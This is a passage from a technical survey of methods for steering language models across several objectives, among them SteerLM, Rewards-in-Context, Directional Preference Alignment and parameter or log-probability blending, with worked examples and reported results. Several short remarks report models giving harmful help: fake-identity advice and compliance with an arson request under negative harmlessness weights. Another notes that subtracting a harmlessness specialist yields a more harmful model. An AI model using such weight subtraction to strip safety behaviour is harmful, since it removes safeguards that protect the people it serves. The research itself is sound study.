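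To use the model, a user writes the desired scores in the same format. Step 3 uses the same training method that Keskar and colleagues used for control codes, but with a list of numbers in place of the code. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea during pretraining, with a vocabulary of 844 text features.

The scores let the model learn from bad replies without imitating them. Dong and colleagues compared versions of a 43-billion-parameter model on 80 test questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. After fine-tuning on Open Assistant without scores, the model earned 79.7% as many points as ChatGPT 3.5. It reached 96.2% with the human ratings in the prompt and 104.2% with all four steps, though the fourth step added only half a percentage point.

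Seven attributes with ten levels each allow ten million combinations. The training data contained about 400,000 conversations, so most combinations cannot have appeared in it. Step 4 adds few of the missing ones. Dong and colleagues listed the combinations already in the data, kept those with a quality of 9, and drew their requests from that list. They also labeled each new answer with the scores it received rather than the scores requested, so a requested combination gains no example if the model fails to produce it.

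Dong and colleagues tested two of the dials. For toxicity, they used 100 prompts from a collection of attempts to provoke bad replies, and set the dial to 0, 3, 6 and 9. A separate classifier, which scores toxicity from 0 to 1, gave averages of 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. Toxicity rose with each setting, but only by about 0.04 in total. This may be because SteerLM requests normally also set quality and helpfulness to 9, and the data probably contained few replies that were both excellent and toxic.

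Raising the humour setting produced fairly abrupt changes in the model's answers. When asked for a joke, the model said it didn't know any at settings up to 6, but told one at 9. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at low settings and added a quip to the list at 6. At 9 it answered "By spending it with you, of course!", which is more playful but contains no advice. These examples cover only two prompts, so they don't show how the setting affects answers in general.

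A revised version had a wider range. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), raters scored 37,000 replies from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The revised training dropped step 4, which had helped little. Turning up verbosity lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters. Turning up complexity raised the reading level only slightly, from grade 8.5 to 9.1.

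### SteerLM 2.0: checking the model's own answers

In step 3, the model learns to reproduce existing replies, and nothing checks whether its own replies match the requested scores. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for SteerLM 2.0, which adds such a check.

The correction starts by defining the ideal response to a request. Let x be the prompt, y an answer and a the requested scores. Bayes' rule gives

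P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

The last factor is the chance that an ordinary fine-tuned model would write the answer, and the one before it is the chance that the grader would give that answer the requested scores. An ideal model therefore favours answers that read naturally and probably match the requested scores. The grader produces a single number for each attribute, such as 3.2, so SteerLM 2.0 uses a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined to a fixed range, to turn that number into a probability for each possible rating.

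Training then moves the model toward this ideal:

1. The original SteerLM model writes ten answers to each prompt.
2. Each answer gets a weight, P(a | x, y) · P(y | x) / Q′(y | a, x), where Q′ is the original model's probability of writing it. Dividing by Q′ corrects for answers that the original model writes too often. The program rescales the ten weights to add up to 1.
3. The program computes a second set of ten shares from the ratio of the current model's probability to Q′. At the start the two models are identical, so every share is 1/10.
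4. An update raises the probability of each answer whose weight exceeds its share and lowers the probability of the others.

With two answers instead of ten, each share starts at 0.5. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the first answer gets a push of +0.3 and the second −0.3. The pushes shrink to zero as the shares approach the weights.

This target exists even if no answer can earn the requested scores. Suppose a user asks for a helpfulness of 4 and a verbosity of 0, and the grader's curves give a short answer a 0.4% chance of matching those scores and a long answer a 0.1% chance. If both answers are equally natural, the ideal model writes the short one 80% of the time, because only the ratio of the two chances matters.

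*HelpSteer2* leaves open whether this works in practice, because all its SteerLM 2.0 training requested the same combination of scores, with 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory calls for many combinations, but say one was enough for their goal of producing good answers. Their benchmarks didn't vary the requested scores either. On MT Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the score rose from 8.17 with the original method to 8.28 after two rounds. Three other benchmarks showed no improvement.

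The meaning of a score also depends on the rating data. The earlier *HelpSteer* model used 4 for complexity and verbosity by default. Replies in the newer data were about three times as long, and asking for 2 gave better answers. A user who keeps the same setting after the developer changes the rating data may therefore get a different style.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) re-implemented SteerLM, but the resulting model drifted far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity. The re-implementation departed from the original recipe in several ways, including how it obtained its training answers, so SteerLM as published may not have this problem.

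### Rewards-in-Context: from a weighting to target scores

Saying that harmlessness matters more than helpfulness is often easier than choosing a score for each. *Rewards-in-Context* (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on scores in much the same way as SteerLM, but lets the user give a weighting, which a formula converts into target scores.

In the offline stage, reward models score every answer in an existing dataset. The program rescales the scores for each objective to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, rounds them to one decimal place, and writes them after the prompt, each behind its own marker. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model then learns to predict the answer from the prompt and the scores.

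Most answers in such a dataset score near the average on both objectives, and few lie near the Pareto front. The online stage produces more of the scarce ones:

1. The program picks training prompts at random. It requests the maximum score on every objective except one, and a random score on that one.
2. The model writes answers, and the reward models score them.
3. The program discards an answer if it falls below a threshold on all objectives at once. The threshold for each objective is the score that 70% of answers do not exceed, so an answer survives by doing well on at least one objective.
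4. The model trains on the surviving answers and on some examples from the original dataset.

Training RiC with two online rounds took 153 GPU hours. Yang and colleagues compared it with five models that they had trained separately by reinforcement learning, one for each weighting. Training those five took 1,477 GPU hours. RiC had the better Pareto front for harmlessness against helpfulness, for humour against helpfulness, and for two measures of summary quality against faithfulness.

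RiC never trains on weightings, so its behaviour at a weighting such as 80/20 depends on which scores the formula maps that weighting to and how the model responds to them. In the simplest formula, which is proportional, a weight of 0 maps to the lowest score in the range, a weight of 1 to the highest, and equal weights to the midpoint for both rewards. Requesting midpoint scores means asking for an ordinary answer when better ones may exist, and Yang and colleagues found that the proportional formula gave a worse front.

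Their alternative chooses the most valuable targets that satisfy a limit. Let zᵢ be the target for objective i on a scale from 0 to 1, and wᵢ its weight. The formula maximizes

Σ wᵢzᵢ subject to (Σ zᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ 1

The limit is a proxy for the real trade-off between the objectives, and the constant p sets the limit's shape. With two objectives and p = 2, the best targets lie on a quarter circle, at zᵢ = wᵢ / √(w₁² + w₂²). A larger p makes the curve bulge further toward the corner where both targets are at their maximum.

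At p = ∞, the constraint allows every objective to reach its maximum at once, so the solution is to request the maximum for all of them, whatever the weights. The weights would then have no effect, so Yang and colleagues added their own rule. With N objectives, any objective with a weight of at least 1/N gets the maximum as its target, and any with a smaller weight gets zᵢ = N·wᵢ.

The table applies the three formulas to two objectives. The scores run from about −4 to 4 because RiC sets the ends of its range to the smallest and largest of 50,000 random draws from a normal distribution.

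| Weighting | Proportional | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4.0 and −4.0 | 4.0 and −4.0 | 4.0 and −4.0 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 2.4 and −2.4 | 3.8 and −2.1 | 4.0 and −0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.0 and 0.0 | 1.7 and 1.7 | 4.0 and 4.0 |

Both newer formulas beat the proportional one, and their fronts were very similar. Yang and colleagues made p = ∞ the default because it is simpler.

RiC did poorly when the two scores tended to rise together. Yang and colleagues tested it on two reward models trained on similar data, whose scores had a correlation of 0.60, and on the verbosity and complexity of summaries, which had a correlation of 0.35. Neither pair produced a clear front. The researchers suggest that the model learned the correlation, concentrated on one score and ignored the other.

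The first pair is weak evidence of a fault, because there is little to trade off when two graders mostly agree. The second pair is stronger evidence, because a model that followed both numbers could easily write a long summary in simple words. Control codes have a similar problem when one label predicts another, for example when every training text about books is positive.

### An early spread, then a plateau

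Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, tracked how RiC's front changes during training. They used RiC to train a model to summarize Reddit posts, with one reward for summary quality and another for factual consistency with the post, and plotted the front after one, two and three passes through the data. The front was well spread early on but did not improve with further training. Their own method, MO-ODPO, had higher rewards but little spread after one pass, and a much wider spread later. Results were similar when the two rewards were for harmlessness and helpfulness.

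They suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be the cause. By predicting answers from their scores, the model learns which kinds of answer go with which scores, and it learns this quickly from a dataset with a wide range of scores. But the training objective is met once the model reproduces those answers, and it has no term that rewards better ones. Improvement has to come from new data, which RiC's online stage is meant to supply.

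Yang and colleagues did find that the online stage improved the front and the first two rounds both helped. The two results are compatible if new answers stop adding much after a few rounds. Gupta and colleagues also had a competing method to promote, although they approximately matched the computing budgets and described RiC's front as competitive.

In one example of RiC's output, the prompt was about using a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RiC suggested a résumé with a false name and address and warned of trouble if the user got caught. With 80% on harmlessness, it declined. The knob clearly changes the answer, but the first reply is a poor compromise between the two objectives because it gives harmful advice and just adds a warning.

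### When no answer has the requested scores

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, object that users can easily request scores that no answer has. Their example is a request to summarize *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. Perhaps no text fits, since a useful summary of the play takes more than a few words. SteerLM trains on answers paired with the scores they earned, so it has no examples of an impossible combination, and its reply may be uncontrolled.

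The objection applies both when the scores are impossible for that prompt and when they are possible but missing from the training data. These cases call for different remedies. If the scores are only missing, the model may find a correct answer by generalizing, as DCG did with unseen pairs of emotion and dialogue act, but even perfect generalization cannot help when no answer has those scores.

When Wang, Lin and colleagues compared SteerLM with their own method, they chose five levels of verbosity and looked up the highest helpfulness in the dataset at each level. Because each pair of scores came from the data, the comparison did not test impossible requests, though a pair could still be out of reach for a particular prompt.

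Indirect evidence from other experiments suggests that the problem is milder than the objection implies. The *HelpSteer* model is normally prompted for a helpfulness of 4. When the requested verbosity was lowered, its answers became shorter as intended. If the helpfulness setting stayed at 4, these were requests for answers that were both brief and very helpful. Such requests may often be feasible, since the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity was 0.26 in the *HelpSteer* ratings and 0.06 in *HelpSteer2*. However, the experiment reports only the length of the short answers, which may have been less helpful than requested.

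RiC's curve for p = 2 lowers one target as the other rises, in an attempt to keep requests achievable. But the curve is the same for every prompt, so it can't account for whether a question allows an answer that is both short and complete. Yang and colleagues list adapting to the context as future work.

The default, p = ∞, does not attempt this, and at equal weights it requests a score 4 standard deviations above average on both objectives. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about one answer in 30,000 scores that high on one objective. If the two scores are also independent, about one in a billion does so on both, and even fewer do if the objectives conflict. The offline data almost certainly contained no such answer, and for most prompts probably none exists.

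RiC still gave balanced answers at equal weights, and its front was about as good as with the more cautious targets. This is probably because the model had learned how actual scores rise with requested ones. In a test with one objective, Yang and colleagues found that higher requested scores led to higher actual scores, and they suggest that the trend may continue beyond the scores in the data. A model that follows such a trend can respond to an impossible target by scoring as high as it can.

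An impossible request does leave one thing undecided, which is the score that should give way. Suppose three answers to a prompt have these scores out of 100:

- a long answer, with 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity
- a short answer, with 55 and 35
- a near-empty answer, with 5 and 0

A user requests a helpfulness of 100 and a verbosity of 10. By straight-line distance, the short answer is closest to the target at 51, followed by the long one at 58 and the near-empty one at 96. If a shortfall in helpfulness counts double, the long answer is closest, at 78 compared with 93 for the short one. Neither the request nor ordinary SteerLM training specifies how to weigh the two qualities against each other, so models that fit their training data equally well could produce different compromises.

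### Directional Preference Alignment

Wang, Lin and colleagues propose to ask for the exchange rate directly. In their method, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), the request is a list of numbers v, one for each objective, and the model should maximize

R = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + …

This is linear scalarization again, except that the squares of the numbers add up to 1, which makes v a unit vector, and the numbers may be negative. For example, a request of (0.8, −0.6) for helpfulness and verbosity rewards helpfulness and penalizes verbosity. Ordinary weights can't be negative, so a developer who wanted brevity would have to define it as a separate objective.

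The length of the arrow has no effect on which answer wins. Multiplying (0.8, −0.6) by 5 gives (4, −3), which ranks every set of answers in the same order. Only the angle matters, because it determines how much helpfulness must increase to offset an extra point of verbosity, which here is 0.75 points.

In any set of answers, at least one has the highest R, so a request for a direction can always be met. Wang, Lin and colleagues claim this as the advantage over SteerLM. The result also adapts to the prompt, so the same direction can produce one word for a question about a capital city and three paragraphs for one about *Romeo and Juliet*.

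In exchange, the user gives up control over the level. DPA users can't request moderate verbosity, because a linear reward always favours either more or less. DPA also has trouble with dents in the Pareto front. In the earlier example, no weighting, even with negative weights, gives the highest reward to the weaker compromise, which scores 0.45 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A user of SteerLM or RiC could at least request those two scores.

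### How DPA trains

DPA uses rejection sampling, which means generating several answers and keeping the best. Wang, Lin and colleagues started from a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral that could already follow instructions. They also trained a reward model that scores helpfulness and verbosity from 0 to 100. Each round of training then has three steps:

1. For each prompt, draw five directions at random and have the current model write 16 answers for each direction.
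2. Score the answers, compute R for each with the direction that produced it, and keep the best of the 16.
3. Write the direction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question, and fine-tune a model to give the winning answer.

They ran four rounds, each time fine-tuning a fresh copy of the starting model. The rounds alternated between two halves of the prompts, so that the model writing the answers had not trained on those prompts. About 15% of the training examples were original answers from the dataset, to keep the model from losing other abilities.

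DPA's first round needed a model that could already vary its answers, and the starting model had no knob for this. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore trained a SteerLM model and had it write 80 answers per prompt, with different requested scores.

DPA draws its training directions evenly by angle between (1, 0), which counts only helpfulness, and (0.71, −0.71), which penalizes verbosity as strongly as it rewards helpfulness. This 45-degree arc includes no directions that reward verbosity, because training for helpfulness tends to lengthen answers anyway.

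The DPA paper lists ten evenly spaced evaluation directions from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). The last is almost certainly a misprint for (0.71, −0.71). As printed, the evaluation would include directions that reward verbosity, which were deliberately left out of training. With the minus sign restored, all ten directions lie within the trained arc, so the evaluation tests only interpolation.

### The fronts and the outside judge

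After the first round, DPA's front dominated SteerLM's on 2,000 held-out prompts. It also dominated the results of the starting model and of Zephyr-β, a Mistral model with no knob. Zephyr-β was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Each further round moved DPA's front outward, whereas Gupta and colleagues found that RiC plateaued.

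This comparison mixes the effect of asking for a direction with the effect of selecting answers. The SteerLM model trained on existing answers, while every round of DPA selected the best of many new ones. Selection alone can raise the scores. In the first round, a SteerLM model generated all the new answers, and choosing among them by R was enough to produce a better front than SteerLM's own. A closer test would give SteerLM the same number of rounds and the same selection as DPA, so that only the form of the request differed.

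The fronts also rely on scores from the reward model that selected the training answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore ran AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers. DPA still did better than SteerLM, but it lost its clear lead over the DPO model and was only competitive with it. The researchers suggest that this is because their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo judge answers differently.

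### A feasible request with a useless answer

Some answer always scores best, but it may still be a bad answer. The table gives R for the same three answers as before: long (70, 60), short (55, 35) and near-empty (5, 0). The first three directions lie in the arc DPA trained on, and the last three lie beyond it.

| Direction | Long | Short | Near-empty | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 70 | 55 | 5 | Long |
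| (0.8, −0.6) | 20 | 23 | 4 | Short |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 7 | 14 | 4 | Short |
| (0.6, −0.8) | −6 | 5 | 3 | Short |
| (0.28, −0.96) | −38 | −18 | 1 | Near-empty |
| (0, −1) | −60 | −35 | 0 | Near-empty |

At (0.8, −0.6), the user gets a concise and fairly helpful answer. At (0, −1), helpfulness has no weight, so the near-empty answer scores highest. The answer switches from short to near-empty at 55 degrees, ten degrees past the end of the trained arc.

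Wang, Lin and colleagues did not report tests beyond the arc, where the training data are consistent with at least two behaviors. A model that had learned to maximize R would write almost nothing, while one that had learned only to be briefer as the second number falls might keep giving the short answer that scored best at the edge of the training range. An evaluator who measures R would count the near-empty answer as successful generalization and the short one as a failure, though most users would probably prefer the short one.

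The highest-scoring answer can also be useless within the trained range. At (0.71, −0.71), the answer with the largest gap between helpfulness and verbosity scores highest. Suppose a question needs a long reply, so that a long answer scores (70, 70) and a short one (35, 32). Their gaps are 0 and 3, so a near-empty answer with a gap of 5 would beat both. Rejection sampling offers some protection, because it can select only answers the model writes. If the model produces a near-empty reply once in a thousand attempts, one will appear in about 1.6% of batches of 16. But each time such a reply is selected, the next round trains on it, and the model becomes more likely to write similar replies when given that direction.

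## Blending models at untrained weightings: Rewarded Soups, MOD and CLP

SteerLM, RiC and DPA each train one model that takes the user's preferences as input. A developer can instead train a specialist for each objective, such as one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and blend them when a user picks a weighting. The specialists are trained only at the corner weightings, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so every other weighting is unseen.

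### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, blend the specialists' parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what a model writes. They take several copies of one pretrained model and fine-tune each copy by reinforcement learning on a different reward. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of two specialists, a user who gives the first objective a weight of w gets the model

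θ = w·θ₁ + (1 − w)·θ₂

The result is a single model the same size as either specialist, so it runs just as fast. Two objectives need only two training runs, however many weightings users ask for.

A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and averaging the parameters of networks trained from scratch generally fails. Rewarded Soups relies on an empirical finding called linear mode connectivity. If two models start from the same pretrained model and training moves neither of them far, performance stays high all along the straight line between their parameters. On this basis, Rame and colleagues adopt the working hypotheses that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the specialists' scores, and that the averaged models together make up the Pareto front.

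Rewarded Soups tested both hypotheses on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using one reward for the completeness of a summary and another for its factual accuracy. For comparison, the paper also trained separate models on weighted sums of the two rewards. The soups and the separately trained models produced fronts of much the same shape. The area between the front and an ideal point, where smaller is better, was slightly larger for the soups on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly smaller on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

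Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging the specialists' parameters works because it approximates averaging their predictions, as long as the parameters stay close together. In an image-captioning test, averaging the predictions gave better results but required running both models. They acknowledge that linear mode connectivity has no full theoretical guarantee, and their proof that the soups are close to optimal covers only a simplified case with quadratic rewards.

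### Why mixing probabilities should work

Mixing predictions has a firmer basis. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) call their version multi-objective decoding (MOD). At each step, every specialist model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the prompt and the text so far. For each token, MOD multiplies the logarithm of each specialist's probability by its objective's weight and adds the results, then picks the token with the highest total.

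The justification starts from the formula for the best policy under the penalty for drifting. For a perfect specialist trained on reward rᵢ, it gives

πᵢ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(rᵢ(y)/β) / Zᵢ

where π₀ is the starting model and Zᵢ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms, multiplying by the weights and adding gives

Σ wᵢ log πᵢ(y) = (Σ wᵢ) log π₀(y) + (1/β) Σ wᵢrᵢ(y) − constant

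If the weights add up to 1, the right-hand side is the logarithm of π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) plus the constant, where R = Σ wᵢrᵢ. This is the log-probability of y under the best policy for the weighted reward, so mixing perfect specialists gives the same model as perfect training at the requested weighting.

The derivation doesn't require positive weights. The weights (2, −1) also add up to 1, and their blend is the best policy for a reward that counts the first objective twice and subtracts the second. The derivation does require the specialists to have the same starting model and β.

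The earlier example with three possible answers illustrates the result. Their scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are A (0.9, 0.1), B (0.6, 0.6) and C (0.1, 0.9), and the starting model writes each of them equally often. With β = 0.1, the probabilities are as follows:

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.03% |
| Harmlessness specialist | 0.03% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
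| Coin toss between the specialists | 47.6% | 4.7% | 47.6% |
| Log-probabilities mixed equally | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |

Neither specialist writes the compromise B more than 5% of the time, but the blend writes it 58% of the time, exactly as a model trained for equal weights would. B is the blend's most likely answer because each of the others has a tiny probability under one of the specialists. A blend can therefore produce a kind of answer that is rare for every specialist, provided their small probabilities are accurate.

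### What breaks in practice

Real specialists are imperfect. Shi and colleagues prove that the blend falls short of the best possible value by at most

2 · exp(C) · L

where C limits how far the specialists are from the starting model, and L is the largest error in any specialist's log-probability for any answer. The second condition is demanding because it includes answers that a specialist almost never writes. If β is 0.01 in the example, the helpfulness specialist should write B about once in ten trillion attempts. Reinforcement learning works on answers that the model samples, so it would have no occasion to correct an error in that probability.

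Specialists trained without any penalty don't contain the information needed to find the best compromise. In an example from Shi and colleagues, one specialist always writes answer A and the other always writes answer B. The best compromise is answer C under one set of rewards and answer D under another, but both sets produce the same two specialists, so no blending rule that uses only the specialists can be right in both cases.

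Another difficulty is that the derivation concerns whole answers, while MOD chooses one token at a time. Suppose two specialists both begin with X 52% of the time and Y 48%. After Y, both always give the same ending. After X, one chooses ending a 99% of the time and the other chooses ending b 99% of the time. MOD starts with X because X is more probable. Yet in the correct equal-weight blend, the complete answer starting with Y is about nine times as probable as either answer starting with X, because each ending after X has only a 1% probability under one of the specialists. Shi and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation of MOD.

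Averaging parameters has no such guarantee, even when the specialists are perfect. A language model's attention layers, which control how much each word draws on the others, multiply together two sets of parameters called Q and K. Reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before. But averaging the original with the reversed copy sets Q and K to zero, so two models that behave identically can have a useless average. Fine-tuning from a shared starting model is unlikely to reverse signs like this, so soups may still work despite the lack of a general guarantee. If the specialists differ only in their final linear layer, averaging parameters is equivalent to mixing log-probabilities.

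MOD generally did better than Rewarded Soups in experiments. Shi and colleagues trained separate Llama 2 models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. MOD had the better Pareto front for each pair of objectives, and its overall reward was 12.8% higher when all three had equal weight. Models trained separately for each weighting still did better than MOD at trading off harmlessness against humour.

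MOD can also combine models of different sizes if they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With equal weights, the blend scored 55.7% on a reasoning test, where the best single model scored 49.4%. But it solved only 22.0% of the coding problems, while the weakest single model solved 26.2%. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the blend solved 45.1%, more than the coding model's own 41.7%. The three models had not all trained with a drift penalty from a shared start, so the derivation gives little assurance about blending them.

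### Weights outside the range from 0 to 1

Shi and colleagues also tested MOD beyond the corners, where one weight is negative. They used two specialists built from Alpaca 7B with DPO, one trained to give better answers and the other to give safer ones. Reward models scored the results:

| Weights (helpful, harmless) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 7.28 | −8.26 | 15.5 |
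| (2, −1) | 7.45 | −11.96 | 19.4 |
| (3, −2) | 8.59 | −13.47 | 22.1 |
| (4, −3) | 8.68 | −13.78 | 22.5 |
| (5, −4) | 7.49 | −14.88 | 22.4 |

Harmlessness fell at every step, as the settings required, while helpfulness rose and then dropped at the last step. Helpfulness minus harmlessness is a better check, because for an ideal model this difference can never fall as the first weight rises. The difference rose quickly at first and then levelled off, and its final drop of 0.1 is small enough to be noise. The knob still worked in the intended direction well outside the usual range, but it had little effect after (3, −2).

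Errors also grow with the size of the weights. With ordinary weights, the error in the mixed log-probability never exceeds the largest specialist error. At (5, −4), it can reach nine times that, because one specialist's error is multiplied by five and the other's by four.

Rewarded Soups did much worse than MOD. When a user asked for help with arson, MOD at (5, −4) complied, whereas the soup kept repeating the word "Start". A soup with these weights equals θ₁ + 4(θ₁ − θ₂), so it lies beyond the first specialist by four times the distance between the two specialists. Linear mode connectivity applies only to models between them. MOD's success also means that someone with a harmlessness specialist can subtract it to get a more harmful model without any harmful training.

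### Training at the weightings in between

A soup might do poorly at intermediate weightings because averaged parameters cannot represent a good compromise, or because nothing in training prepared them to do so. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, separate these explanations. Their method, CLP, can use the same structure as a soup, with a full set of parameters for each reward and a weighted average of the sets. The difference is that CLP trains the average:

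1. Draw a prompt and a random weighting.
2. Average the parameter sets with that weighting and have the resulting model write an answer.
3. Score the answer with the same weighting and subtract the penalty for drifting.
4. Update all the parameter sets to make good answers more likely.

A smaller version, attn-CLP, keeps separate copies of only the attention layers and shares the rest. The smallest, logit-CLP, keeps separate copies of only the final layer.

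Most of the experiments used XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, and a T5 model with 220 million parameters. One reward measured whether the article supported the summary and favoured short summaries. The other two measured overall quality and word overlap with a reference summary, and favoured longer ones. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues repeated the test on Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset with a 3-billion-parameter model.

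With all three rewards, the soup did best at the corners, where all the weight is on one reward and the soup is just the specialist for that reward. Full CLP consistently beat it at the intermediate weightings. Since the two share the same structure, averaged parameters can evidently represent better compromises than the soup produces, and the soup's weaker results there come from its training. CLP does worse at the corners because its training is shared among many weightings.

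With two rewards, full CLP and attn-CLP had fronts that largely dominated the soup's. A model that read its weighting from the prompt also dominated the soup, but its results were bunched together, a sign of mode collapse. The prompted model's results spread out with size, from a single point on the 60-million-parameter T5 to a much wider front on the 770-million-parameter T5. Logit-CLP often collapsed too, although it is the version closest to the theory behind MOD. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues suggest that a single layer is too small to hold the differences between weightings. How widely the results spread also depended on which weightings were sampled most often in training.

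The CLP paper also checked the results without the training rewards by having Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare summaries of 2,000 articles. Gemini judged conciseness at a weighting of 80/20 and quality at 20/80. Full CLP's win rate was 4.9 percentage points above the soup's, and attn-CLP's was 9.5 points above. CLP therefore kept a modest advantage with an outside judge.

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues also argue that mixing log-probabilities cannot create new behaviour. In their example, three answers earn rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). With no penalty for drifting, each specialist always produces the answer that its own reward scores highest, so no blend produces the third answer, which is best at equal weights. The soup failed on this problem and CLP solved it. The argument is strictly true only without a penalty, since mixing raised B from 5% to 58% in the earlier table. It still matters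 in practice because CLP's main experiments weighted the penalty at just 1%, and specialists trained this way may retain little reliable information about compromises.

### Putting the weighting into an adapter

CLP's full version stores a complete model for each reward. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put the weighting into a small adapter, a set of extra parameters added to a frozen model. The adapter changes each of the model's weight matrices W₀ to

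W = W₀ + Σ σⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ + s · Σ wᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each product uvᵀ is a fixed pattern of changes to the matrix, and the number in front of it, called a singular value, sets its strength. The first sum has eight patterns whose strengths σ are learned and stay the same for every user. The second has one pattern per objective, with the user's weight wᵢ as its strength. Adjusting the weights therefore changes only the few singular values in the second sum.

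The factor s is also learned, separately for each matrix. The learned strengths σ ranged from about 0.00001 to 0.01, so an unscaled weight of 0.5 would have overwhelmed them. Every fixed value of s that the researchers tried produced considerably worse fronts.

Like CLP, Panacea trains at random weightings. With reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness, it reached a hypervolume of 915 on Llama 1, compared with 517 for Rewarded Soups. When the researchers added conciseness as a third objective, most of the soup's results clustered in one corner, while Panacea's were evenly spread. With DPO, the researchers calculated hypervolume from how often the models ranked pairs of answers correctly, and the gap almost disappeared, with Panacea at 0.322 and the soup at 0.319 on Llama 1. The harm from skipping intermediate weightings therefore depends on the training method and the metric.

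Panacea also outperformed eleven models trained separately, one for each test weighting. Zhong, Ma and colleagues attribute this to transfer between objectives. The result implies that the separate models fell short of the best possible policies, so they are an imperfect benchmark for other methods.

Zhong, Ma and colleagues argue that Panacea's error at unseen weightings shrinks as training samples more weightings, whereas nothing comparable limits a soup's error between its corners. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of this kind in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* for a different knob, α, which sets the fraction of worst answers that training tries to improve. A low α therefore guards against rare but severe failures.

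Suppose the trained settings are at most h apart, and the model's score is within ε of the best possible at each of them. Suppose also that neither the model's score nor the best possible score changes by more than L per unit of the setting. Moving from an untrained setting to a trained neighbour then changes each score by at most Lh, so the shortfall at the untrained setting is at most

ε + 2Lh

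Training at more closely spaced settings makes h smaller. For a soup of two specialist models, h is the knob's full range, so the bound gives almost no assurance. The bound also covers only settings inside the trained range.

Liu and colleagues conditioned their model through its parameters, as CLP does, but added a small network that converts α into blending weights, because α affects the objective nonlinearly. This gave more reliable control than writing α in the prompt. At untrained levels of α inside the range, the model was competitive with or better than a baseline that mixed log-probabilities.

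### Specialists with some interest in the other objective

Gupta and colleagues found that stronger specialists do not necessarily make a better soup. They trained specialists with online DPO, in which the model writes two answers, a reward model picks the better one, and training makes that one more likely. The soup scored highest on each single objective and had a very wide front, but its trade-offs were worse than those of MO-ODPO, which reads the weighting from the prompt and took the same total time to train.

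They attribute this to the specialists' poor scores on the reward they weren't trained for. Training doesn't penalize a helpfulness specialist for becoming more harmful, and an average that includes this specialist keeps some of that harmfulness.

One response is to train each specialist on a mixture of rewards. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, explain why with a model that has just two parameters, x and y. The rewards are

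r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²
r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). An ordinary soup with equal weights is halfway between them, at (2, 0). The best point for equal weights is (2, −0.6), because the second reward is four times as sensitive to y and should have more influence over it. The soup does not account for this difference, so its average reward is −3.5, compared with −2.6 at the best point.

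If we instead train one specialist with 60% of the weight on r₁ and the other with 60% on r₂, their best points are about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). The average of these points is (2, −0.58), which is almost optimal. Each specialist is trained partly on the other's reward, and their best points are close enough that a straight line between them stays near the true path.

The blending coefficients also have to change, since each specialist is now trained on a mix of rewards. Xie and colleagues put the specialists' training weights into a matrix and use its inverse to convert the user's weighting into coefficients. With the specialists above, equal weights still give coefficients of (0.5, 0.5), and a request for 60% on r₁ gives the first specialist unchanged.

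At the corners, however, the conversion extrapolates. A weighting of (1, 0) gives coefficients of 3 and −2, which produce a point of about (1, 0.06), far from the best point of (1, 1). Mixing the training rewards can thus improve results in the middle of the range but worsen them at the ends. The problem is smaller when the specialists differ more from one another. With 80% of the weight on the main reward, the coefficients at the corner are only 1.33 and −0.33. Xie and colleagues require the main reward to have more than half the weight, and compare several values in short training runs before choosing one. They report that Bone Soups gave better control and better trade-offs than existing merging methods.

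### Adapters that train together

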